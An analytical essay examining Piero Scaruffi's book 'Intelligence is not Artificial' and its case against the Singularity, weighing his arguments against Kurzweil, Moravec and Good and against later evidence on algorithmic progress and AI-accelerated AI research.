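# Piero Scaruffi's case against the Singularity in "Intelligence is not Artificial"

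## Scaruffi, his book and the idea it attacks

*Intelligence is not Artificial* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by Piero Scaruffi, an Italian-American cultural historian of Silicon Valley who worked in AI in the 1980s. It criticizes the idea of the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines become more intelligent than humans and humans can no longer understand or control them. Scaruffi argues that the news media and start-up culture exaggerate progress in AI, and that the Singularity is not coming any time soon. He first made the case in a 2013 essay and expanded it until 2018 or 2019, so all of it predates ChatGPT.

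### The author and the editions

Piero Scaruffi took a degree in mathematics at the University of Turin. By his own account in *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2016), he entered AI in 1985, and he published his first book on the subject, a guide for programmers, in 1987. He led the Silicon Valley AI center of Olivetti, the Italian computer manufacturer, and then spent a few years at Intellicorp, an early AI start-up. Those were the boom years of expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules collected from human specialists. The boom disappointed him, and he later wrote that expert systems spread less than their makers had expected, partly because the specialists had little wish to build copies of themselves. He has since been a visiting scholar at Harvard and Stanford, co-written a history of Silicon Valley (2011) and run scaruffi.com, a website of some 10,000 pages best known for its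 music criticism.

The earliest version of the argument is *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon* (Scaruffi, 2013), an essay dated 11 February 2013 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. It makes most of the later book's points much more briefly. The book followed within the year as *Demystifying Machine Intelligence* (2013). Its blurb already contains the two harshest judgements of the later preface, that progress in AI has been "negligible" and that "singularity" is a non-scientific term. In 2016 Scaruffi revised the book and renamed it *Intelligence is not Artificial*. That edition is free to download.

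A much larger edition of *Intelligence is not Artificial* came out in April 2018. Its contents list marks about ninety of some two hundred entries as new (Scaruffi, 2018). Most of the new chapters tell the history of AI, from the symbolic programs of the 1950s to deep learning and AlphaZero, and a smaller group deals with what Scaruffi calls vast algorithmic bureaucracies. On another page of his site, he calls the expanded book the "2019 edition" (Scaruffi, 2019). The ISBN is the same, so this is probably the 2018 book with some later changes. He describes the added history as lengthy and "frequently boring". Chinese editions appeared in 2017 and 2020.

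None of the main chapters on the Singularity is marked "2018 addition". Scaruffi made small changes to some of them, but he essentially made his case against the Singularity between 2013 and 2016, so it is fairest to read it as a response to the AI of those years.

The book appears to have very few independent reviews. Scaruffi's own site quotes praise from the founder of a hackerspace, a consulting professor at Stanford and a cofounder of the Burning Man festival. He chose the quotations himself, and they offer little evidence about whether his arguments are right.

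### What "Singularity" means

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account critical of the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. In the idea Scaruffi attacks, the function is the rate of progress. Kurzweil, the idea's best-known proponent, concedes that growth rates would stay finite, though they would look infinite to the people living through them.

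In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a technological "singularity" in a 1986 novel, and in a 1993 paper he tied the event to the arrival of "entities with greater than human intelligence".

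Scaruffi has used the same definition of the Singularity since 2013: machines so intelligent that humans can neither control nor understand them. This is close to Vinge's definition but leaves out the merger of people with their machines, which Kurzweil considers central. In Kurzweil's version, only people who stay unenhanced become unable to understand the machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity, when the merger multiplies human intelligence a billionfold.

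### The argument in four premises

Scaruffi sums up the case for the Singularity as two beliefs, that AI is making dramatic progress and that this progress is accelerating. Its proponents offer more than that. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. Technological progress is accelerating as never before.
2. It will go on accelerating.
3. Faster computers will bring machines to human-level intelligence and then beyond it.
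4. Machines of that kind will design better machines, which will design better ones in turn.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001, and that the first 100 of those will take only 25 calendar years. Both figures follow if one counts each decade at the rate reached at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 for the century, and 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 for the first 25 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century's total is (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years, and the first 25 years yield 67. That difference hardly affects the argument, but the unit is a bigger worry, because a "year of progress" has no agreed measure. Kurzweil counts paradigm shifts, fundamental changes of method such as the step from biological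 evolution to toolmaking, and another historian could pick different ones.

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to last, though he agrees that every technology that grows exponentially eventually reaches a limit. His Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that technological progress grows exponentially, applies to the succession of technologies, not to any single one. Each generation of tools helps to build the next, success attracts more money, and when one method reaches its limit another takes over. His main evidence is a plot of the computing speed a thousand dollars bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He calculates that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors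 and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. Scaruffi's 2016 warning that Moore's law may be ending is therefore consistent with Kurzweil's argument. To contradict Kurzweil, Scaruffi would also have to show that nothing will replace it.

The argument that fast computers will lead to intelligent ones owes most to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In an online book preview, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he compared the edge and motion detectors of the human retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job. He estimated that matching the retina would take about 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about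 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s and argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as efficiently as the retina, which nobody had shown. It also covers only capacity, and a computer with enough capacity still needs the right program. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed with him in the 1970s. McCarthy thought that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theory, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Scaruffi sides with McCarthy. He calls the leap from faster, smaller and cheaper computers to intelligent ones an "indirect assumption", and he wrote in 2013 that only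 a conceptual breakthrough would make him believe truly intelligent machines were coming.

The last premise comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Kurzweil describes the same loop in terms of speed. A thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's would do a millennium of work in a year, including work on making themselves even faster.

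Good's inference is sound up to "could design better machines". Concluding that an explosion will follow requires assuming that each round of improvement is large enough and quick enough to keep the process going. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would be finite and improvement would level off.

Some of the four premises could be true and others false. Good's argument doesn't use the first two, which I think is the most important point about the structure.

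Good's loop would hold even if progress were slow and steady, provided that somebody eventually built the first ultraintelligent machine. Scaruffi calls unprecedented acceleration the premise of the theory, and his chapter on its origins, expanded in 2018, covers Moravec, Ray Solomonoff, Marvin Minsky, Vinge and Kurzweil but does not mention Good. If he is right that progress today is not unusually fast, that undermines Kurzweil's dates but not Good's loop.

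### Five reasons and three claims

In the preface, Scaruffi presents himself as "a historian, not a futurist", who may not know the future but at least knows the past. He then gives five reasons for not fearing AI:

1. Most of its achievements are not that impressive on inspection.
2. Most of the apparent intelligence of machines comes from the structured environments that people build for them, surroundings regular enough for a simple machine to work in.
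3. The acceleration that people perceive today is not unique in history.
4. Superhuman, or at least non-human, intelligence has always been around, in animals and in devices such as the clock.
5. The future of human intelligence worries him more than that of machine intelligence.

These are reasons not to be afraid, which is a separate question from whether the Singularity is near. The historical point counts against the first premise of the argument, and the two points about machines' achievements and surroundings count against the third. The remaining two would hold even if the Singularity were due next year. A clock keeps time better than any human, but nobody expects it to design a better clock. Scaruffi is also not hostile to AI. He told a Chinese magazine that his fear was that AI would not arrive soon enough, according to interview notes he put online in *Humankind 2.0* (Scaruffi,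 2016).

Scaruffi also does not separate three claims that need different evidence: that the Singularity is not near, that the concept is unscientific, and that real progress in AI has been negligible.

The subtitle makes a claim only about timing. In a postscript titled "What i did not Say", Scaruffi says he never called artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level intelligence across tasks) impossible, and argued only that it requires a major revolution in the field. He sets no date, but suggests that if AGI takes centuries, synthetic biology or some other invention may make intelligent machines irrelevant before anyone builds them.

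He goes further in the 2016 chapter on superhuman intelligence, where he tentatively concludes that machines can be as intelligent as humans but not more so. In the postscript he denies having argued this, saying that superhuman intelligence is already everywhere. The two passages are consistent only if "superhuman" means generally superior to humans in the chapter and better at a single task, like the clock, in the postscript. His argument that machines cannot be more intelligent than humans draws on the physicist David Deutsch. Humans will eventually understand whatever obeys laws that formulas can express, he argues, so no machine could be too intelligent for them to understand. Even if this is true, it does not rule out Good's machine. A machine that did in an afternoon what takes humanity a century would far surpass any human, even if people could later understand its results.

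Scaruffi calls the concept unscientific because it lacks a clear definition. He asks what a superhuman intelligence could do that no human ever could. If the answer is that humans cannot conceive of it, he says, the belief is on a level with belief in angels. That is a fair complaint about some Singularity writing, but it does not apply to Good's definition, which requires only better performance at things people already do. Scaruffi quoted Good's 1965 paper in his own essay. He also complained there that nobody had published a roadmap of predictions, with milestones such as crossing a street. Moravec and Kurzweil had not predicted when machines would be able to cross a street, but they had published figures and dates that could turn out wrong, which is much of what is expected of a scientific claim. The charge is also hard to reconcile with Scaruffi's subtitle, because nobody can say that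 the Singularity is not coming soon if the word has no clear meaning.

When Scaruffi calls progress "negligible", he is talking about the past, and his meaning depends on the word "real", which he puts before both "progress" and "Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 he called AI "a colossal failure" so far and saw no conceptual breakthrough since the 1980s. In the postscript he grants "a lot of progress", but credits it mainly to cheaper, smaller and faster processors and to better structured environments. So he considers the growth of new ideas negligible, and he can admit almost any improvement in what machines do without giving up the claim.

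That makes it weak support for the claim about timing. Moravec had said all along that the speed of progress depends on hardware, and a record in which machines improved mainly because processors did roughly matches his prediction. If Moravec is right, machines could reach human level without the breakthrough Scaruffi is waiting for.

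## Is progress accelerating towards a Singularity?

Scaruffi responds to the premise of unprecedented acceleration as a historian. He argues that people think their own age is uniquely fast because they know the present much better than the past. This is one of the oldest parts of the book. The online version, *A Look at the Evidence* (Scaruffi, 2018), still gives 2013 as the year of writing.

### The generation of 1900

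Scaruffi's main example of rapid progress is the generation around 1900. People of that era got their first telephones, records, cars, airplanes and radios. Physicists produced relativity and quantum mechanics, and electrical appliances changed how people lived. He sees mostly gradual refinement since 1945. People still drive cars and fly in airplanes, and he thinks the bullet train is probably the only new means of transport in fifty years to have made long journeys much faster. He also finds earlier bursts, such as the thirteenth century, with spectacles and mechanical clocks, and the late fifteenth, with the printing press and the ocean voyages.

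The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later period. By his own dates, the "one generation" lasts more than forty years, from the telephone of 1876 to the radio stations of the early 1920s. He also treats the jet as a kind of airplane rather than a new invention, but by that rule the early car was a kind of carriage. He judges the postwar years largely by household objects, which leaves out satellites, organ transplants and the contraceptive pill.

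The comparison still weakens Kurzweil's case somewhat. If the rate of progress had doubled every ten years throughout the twentieth century, the second half would have brought 32 times as much progress as the first. Scaruffi points out that a kitchen of the 1950s was very different from one of the 1900s, while today's is very similar to one from the 1960s. Computing improved by far more than a factor of 32, but kitchens, clothes and trains did not, so the acceleration in computing does not show that technology as a whole is accelerating.

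Scaruffi also distinguishes change from progress. In 1775, news of the American Revolution took 40 days to reach the English public. Seven decades later, the telegraph carried news of the Mexican War to Washington in minutes. He calls that real progress and doubts that email was a comparable revolution. Some of his other examples are complaints about beeping appliances and poor phone lines, but the telegraph is a good example of diminishing returns. Once a message takes minutes, no later invention can save more than those minutes. Intelligence may or may not have a similar limit, and the Singularity does not depend on whether the change is for the better.

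### Exponential growth before Moore's law

Scaruffi denies that Moore's law sets computing apart, because most successful inventions spread exponentially for a while. The United States had five radio stations in 1921 and 525 in 1923. Five countries built almost 200,000 airplanes during the First World War, within 15 years of the Wright brothers' first flight. (His national figures actually add up to nearly 210,000.)

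Cars are the clearest example. US factories produced 11,200 in 1903 and 1.5 million in 1916, and both numbers match the standard historical statistics. Output grew 134-fold in those 13 years, which means it doubled about seven times, or once every 22 months, slightly faster than Moore's law. In 1929 the factories made about 4.5 million passenger cars, only three times as many as in 1916, so the doubling time had grown to roughly eight years. At the old pace they would have made 200 million cars that year, more than one for each of the country's roughly 120 million people.

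However, car output measures how widely a product has spread, which has to flatten once most households own one, while Moore's law measures a property of the product, which is limited by physics and cost. The computing boom has also lasted much longer than the car boom. Kurzweil's figures imply that computing speed per thousand dollars doubled about 21 times between 1910 and 1966, before the microchip had made much difference.

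Earlier curves therefore show that exponential growth ends, which Kurzweil accepts, but not when it will end in computing. They also do not rule out continued growth through a series of such curves. Processor speed is an example. In *The Singularity as the Outcome of Exponential Progress* (Scaruffi, 2018), the online version of another chapter, Scaruffi complains that the most expensive processors of 2017 ran at about 4 gigahertz, some 200 times slower than a terahertz. Clock speeds had barely risen since the mid-2000s, but chip makers had responded by putting more processors on each chip. KiloCore, an experimental chip he mentions in the same passage, executes 1.78 trillion instructions a second because it has 1,000 small processors, each with a slower clock than the chips he compares it with. Total computation kept growing after clock speeds stalled, and deep learning depends on this kind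 of parallel hardware.

Scaruffi's warning about the end of Moore's law has held up less well than his account of history. In 2016 he reported that Intel would not go beyond its 7-nanometer technology. Intel now sells chips made with a process it calls 18A, for 1.8 nanometers, though such names no longer describe a physical dimension.

Still, a new technology does not always take over when progress in an old one slows, and transport supports Scaruffi on this point. Railways and then airplanes raised the speed of long journeys for well over a century, but Concorde, the supersonic airliner, retired in 2003 without a successor. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns describes a pattern in computing's past and does not guarantee that computing won't stall as transport did.

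### Hardware and algorithms

Scaruffi also makes a more specific claim, that only the hardware has accelerated. He says that machines have improved through miniaturization, and that to equate this with intelligence is "like equating an improved wallet to wealth". He thinks that AI depends on algorithms, the step-by-step methods that a computer carries out, and he saw little progress in them. He found it hard to name a program that nobody could have written fifty years earlier in Fortran, a programming language of the 1950s. But Fortran can express any algorithm, so he would have found this hard however much algorithms had improved. Programmers fifty years ago lacked knowledge of the newer algorithms.

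Scaruffi calls Kurzweil's chart of computing growth "bogus". He objects first that it starts with electromechanical tabulators, and says that comparing these with computers is like comparing a windmill with a horse. This objection is weak, since one can compare any two things that do the same work. Watt popularized the unit of horsepower to compare steam engines with horses. Scaruffi's second objection, that the chart does not separate hardware from algorithms, is better. He would like to see a chart titled "Exponential Growth in Computational Math".

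Researchers can now draw something close to it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, define algorithmic progress as a fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. They first need a single scale of ability, because each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is useful only for a few years, until models score close to 100%. They assume that

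score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, an old model and a new one get places on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

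The next step separates computation from methods:

C = k log F + b.

Here F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit from more of them, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models within three of Meta's families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Models in one family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in training computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. This lets log F fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year with no loss of capability, and e^1.77 is about 6. Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. The computation needed halved every four to five months, compared with a doubling about every two years under Moore's law.

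The estimate is very uncertain. The LLaMA 2 family implies a fourfold yearly gain and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 (no algorithmic progress) to 50. On the central estimate, better methods alone added about 0.3 units of capability a year, slightly more than half of the 0.55 units by which the best models improved.

Kaplan (2026) goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

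This is strong evidence against the claim that hardware accounts for nearly all the progress, at least for the 2020s. It is much weaker evidence about the period before 2016, because the LLaMA families date from 2023 and 2024. In this method, b also captures everything except training computation, including better training data and the extra computation that recent "reasoning" models use to work through a problem before they answer. Scaruffi could fairly call some of that brute force. He could add that a gain in efficiency is not a conceptual breakthrough like the discovery of the structure of DNA, to which he credits the rapid progress of genetics.

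But the case for the Singularity depends on machines becoming more capable, whether or not the ideas behind them are deep. Algorithms and hardware are also harder to separate than Scaruffi assumes, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Moravec's view that better hardware brings better programs.

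### Machines that build better machines

Scaruffi finds a precedent for the self-improvement loop from about 1776, when John Wilkinson used James Watt's steam engines to make the metal for more of Watt's engines. (Scaruffi says steel, but Wilkinson supplied iron cylinders, and cheap steel came only in the 1850s.) The loop sped up for a while, until electric motors made the steam engine obsolete.

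The loop could equally be said to have moved from steam engines to electric motors, since Scaruffi himself notes that manufacturers then used electric motors to make parts for better ones. His more important observation is that these loops ran "with human intermediaries designing the improvements". Watt's engine supplied only power, whereas in Good's loop the machine does the designing, so the history of steam is not enough to settle whether Good's loop would run away.

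The book's next chapter contains a better precedent for a runaway loop that failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Scaruffi lists this as a failed exponential forecast, but exponential growth never reaches infinity. A population N grows exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to N. If the rate is proportional to N² instead, then N = A / (T − t) for some constant A, which becomes infinite at time T. This mathematical singularity comes from a feedback loop in which a larger population raises the growth rate per person, for example by inventing better ways to produce food. The pattern fitted a long historical record well, but it broke within about a decade of the forecast because people began to have fewer children,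 a change the equation did not include.

People can now measure whether machines have started to do the designing. In the online chapter, Scaruffi wrote that "we don't even have software that can write other software". By 2026 Claude was writing about four-fifths of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The most detailed evidence on what this does to the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities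 Index, which uses the stitching method of Ho and colleagues. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the difference. It guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

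On this scale, capability rises with the logarithm of training computation, so a straight line represents exponential growth in effective training computation. An upward bend means growth faster than exponential. Ho and colleagues had found that progress across all developers had already sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, although their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If both estimates are right, the pace is now three to four times what it was in early 2024.

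The 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. It covers only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link between performance on these tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain.

The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, so Anthropic has data for something like the chart Scaruffi asked for. Outsiders can't see that data and have to trust METR's judgment, although METR took no payment and disclosed what kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

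In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of capability, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra estimates about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

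Direct measurements of this speed-up are poor. In a July note, METR (2026) considered an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce. If coding once took half of their time, a standard economic model gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times, from coding help alone. Cotra's figure would require AI to help a great deal with the rest of their work too. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but self-reports are weak evidence. Controlled experiments have become difficult because many software developers no longer agree to work without AI, as METR (2026) found in February.

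Humans still direct the work. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as a system autonomously designing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet". The Next Web reports that human review of AI-written code has become a bottleneck at the company. Scaruffi's "human intermediaries" are therefore still there, but they no longer do all the designing, and the analogy with steam fails on that point.

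It is much less clear how far the loop will go. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the path of automated AI research. The record of faster progress also covers only one year, which is much shorter than the record behind von Foerster's forecast.

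### The missing productivity boom

Scaruffi argues that if progress were accelerating, productivity growth should accelerate too. He reports that it averaged 1.3% a year over the last 30 years, against 1.8% in the previous 40. He does not specify the measure of productivity. In official US statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by close to 3% in the decade after 1995, when companies adopted computers and the internet. It then slowed to about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and recovered to around 2% between 2019 and 2025. These rates are higher than his, but they support his conclusion because they show no lasting acceleration in the US economy as a whole.

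However, the figures don't fit well with Scaruffi's own history. They show faster growth from the 1940s to the 1980s, mostly the same decades in which he says innovation was gradual and incremental. The natural explanation is that people were still spreading and perfecting the inventions of 1900, and Scaruffi writes that it can take decades or even centuries to take full advantage of a new technology. But if productivity lags invention by decades, low productivity today can't show that invention today is slow.

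He also suggests that the growth of cities may explain more of the rise in productivity than Moore's law does, because doubling a city's population raises its productivity by 130%. But that figure is for the city's total output, so output per person rises by only 15% (2.3 / 2 = 1.15), which is far too little to support his argument.

Slow productivity growth also does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI could be speeding up research in a few laboratories while adding little to wider economic output, and Good's loop would require faster research only in those laboratories.

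## Are the machines intelligent?

Faster research leads towards a Singularity only if the resulting machines can eventually do the full range of human intellectual work. Scaruffi argues that AI has produced more powerful machines but not more intelligent ones. He attached dates to some of his claims, and in 2023 he retracted part of his case.

### Brute force

Scaruffi calls deep learning "brute-force A.I.". A deep learning program is a network of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right output. He considers this mostly number crunching, made possible by cheap computing power. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processors to train a network that recognized cats. Scaruffi says this took a few months, while a kitten recognizes a cat in a split second.

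*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ng and colleagues, 2012) reports that training the network actually took three days, and that nobody labeled which of the 10 million images showed cats. But Scaruffi's broader point about data still holds. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens.

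Scaruffi makes a similar comparison for energy. He estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, drew 440,000 watts, against 20 for a human brain. He suggests that matching everything else a go master can do might take more than the 15 terawatts that humanity consumes. That would power 34 million AlphaGos, so the estimate assumes that every skill needs its own machine of that size and that all of them run at once.

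*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes the next version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, which needed much less computing power to run. Using a single machine with four specialized chips, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. This is awkward for Scaruffi, who had said a real breakthrough would be a program that played go well with limited knowledge of past games and few steps of calculation before each move. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Even without looking ahead, its network rated only slightly below the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

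AlphaGo Zero came close to meeting Scaruffi's criterion within about sixteen months. He could object that it first played 4.9 million games against itself. But he had also predicted that such a machine would probably wake up at night and write a poem, and AlphaGo Zero could only play go, so his criterion was a poor test of general intelligence.

The strongest part of Scaruffi's complaint in 2016 was that the machines were narrow, since most networks then did only one thing each. He expected developers to answer each new challenge with a new program, and he granted that millions of such programs would be "functionally" equivalent to his mind, or even better. This is a large concession, because Good's argument requires a machine that does intellectual work, whether or not it works like a brain.

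Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, then made most of the separate programs unnecessary. They also learned some of the common sense that Scaruffi thought machines lacked. For example, he wrote that a machine given the sentence "The doll will not fit in the box because it is too big" can only guess whether the doll or the box is too big. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 language models answered more than 90% of such questions correctly.

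### Structured environments

When a machine copes with the world, Scaruffi credits the people who arranged the world for it. In a rich country a bus has marked stops, a displayed destination and a fixed fare, so a robot could ride it by following rules. In a poor country the bus may be an unmarked truck with no timetable. By the same reasoning, a currency desk at a Western airport is easy to automate, but a robot that can change money among the pickpockets on the border between Haiti and the Dominican Republic is very hard to build. He says businesses first reduce a job to a mechanical sequence of steps and then automate those steps.

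This describes much of the automation of Scaruffi's time well. A phone menu works because the caller agrees to press 1 for English. But structure matters for people too. Scaruffi notes that Iranians cross Tehran's boulevards all the time, while most Western tourists spend hours working out how. The tourists struggle because they lack practice in that environment, not because they are less intelligent, and the same could be true of a machine.

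Scaruffi's 2016 prediction that self-driving cars would need roads fitted with devices to direct them at every point has failed. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities, without such devices. Its cars do rely on detailed maps prepared in advance, so some of the structure he expected in the road is now in the software. Nobody has yet shown a driverless car coping with traffic in Lagos or Tehran, which Scaruffi gave as harder examples.

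Language models are a bigger problem for his thesis, since ordinary language is very unstructured. Scaruffi thought machines could do very little with doctors' notes until someone turned them into database entries, but models now work with free text directly. Still, structure helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a model can get immediate feedback from a proof checker or a set of tests.

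### The body and the Scaruffi Test

Scaruffi considers it a basic mistake to compare only the mental activities of humans and machines, because humans are animals and not just brains. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a hidden human from a hidden machine by exchanging written messages with both, so the body plays no part. Scaruffi half-jokingly proposes replacing it with the Scaruffi Test, which gives a robot and a human a football to see who dribbles better. He was not very impressed when a computer beat the world chess champion, but he would be impressed by a robot that dribbled better than Lionel Messi.

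This test of intelligence is flawed because the physicist Stephen Hawking would have failed it. Scaruffi also wouldn't pass a robot that intercepted every ball and shot too hard for any goalkeeper, because he says it would only be doing what clocks and photocopiers do. A reader's comment under the 2013 essay objects that once machines conquer a task, people stop counting it as intelligent. McCarthy had the same complaint about public attitudes to AI. Scaruffi replies that the public is right, because each solution turned out to be demanding mathematics on fast computers. That reply assumes that human intelligence is something other than demanding computation, which is the point in dispute.

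Scaruffi is right that bodily skills are harder to automate than chess. But Moravec made the same observation in the 1980s and still expected human-level machines within decades. Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, does not require physical skill. Designing a better AI system is mostly desk work, and people can keep doing the physical part, such as building chip factories, as long as robots cannot.

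### Copying a brain

Engineers might also try to build an intelligent machine by simulating a brain. Scaruffi objects that nobody knows how detailed the simulation would have to be, which the neuroscientist Paul Nunez calls the "blueprint problem". Reproducing the information that neurons exchange might be enough, or the simulation might have to include the molecules that carry the signals, the electrochemical reactions or even quantum effects. Scaruffi adds that no laboratory had duplicated even the brain of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

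Scaruffi makes an important factual error in both the 2016 book and the 2018 online text, which state that scientists had mapped only the parts of the worm's wiring responsible for specific behaviors. White, Brenner and colleagues (1986) had already published a nearly complete map in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Varshney and colleagues (2011) filled most of the remaining gaps in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) later mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*.

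The correction strengthens his wider point. Forty years after the first map, no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram leaves out the strength of each connection and the chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted.

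However, this is an obstacle to only one way of building an intelligent machine. Scaruffi himself writes that neural networks have improved through computational mathematics, not neuroscience.

### What would count, and when

Scaruffi also doubts that anyone has said what the Singularity would look like. The computers of the 1950s did calculations that only the best mathematicians could attempt, and no human could check the results in a reasonable time. He therefore argues that either the Singularity happened in the 1950s or it is not clear which cognitive task would mark its arrival.

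This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single feat, such as arithmetic, go or proving a famous theorem, as the milestone. It does not work against Good, because his ultraintelligent machine would have to design better machines, and the computers of the 1950s could not design anything.

Scaruffi's timeframe for AGI also depends on the definition. In 2016 he estimated that a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity and social skills, was roughly 200,000 years away. He based this on the time evolution needs to produce a new species at least as intelligent as humans. If engineers only improved existing machines step by step, his estimate for one that could carry on a conversation like his book was "Never".

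He got that answer by extrapolating from the progress he had seen, which he called "very little and very slow". He criticizes Kurzweil for the same kind of extrapolation, and both are weak because the pace of progress can change. He was far more optimistic about biotechnology, which he thought could create an artificial intelligence within a year and a superhuman one within a decade, but ten years later it has done neither.

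### The five-year question

Scaruffi liked to ask believers in accelerating AI, "What can machines do today that they could not do five years ago?" He reports that the answers either described minor refinements or were false, such as the claim that computers could recognize cats. That was a poor example even in 2016. Elsewhere in the same edition, he writes that image recognition had significantly improved and that neural networks sometimes recognized objects better than humans.

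The question is easy to answer in December 2026. Five years ago, no publicly available program could reliably hold a long conversation on almost any subject, turn a description into a substantial working program, or help prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Scaruffi had thought it might take centuries for machines to converse with him as his friends did.

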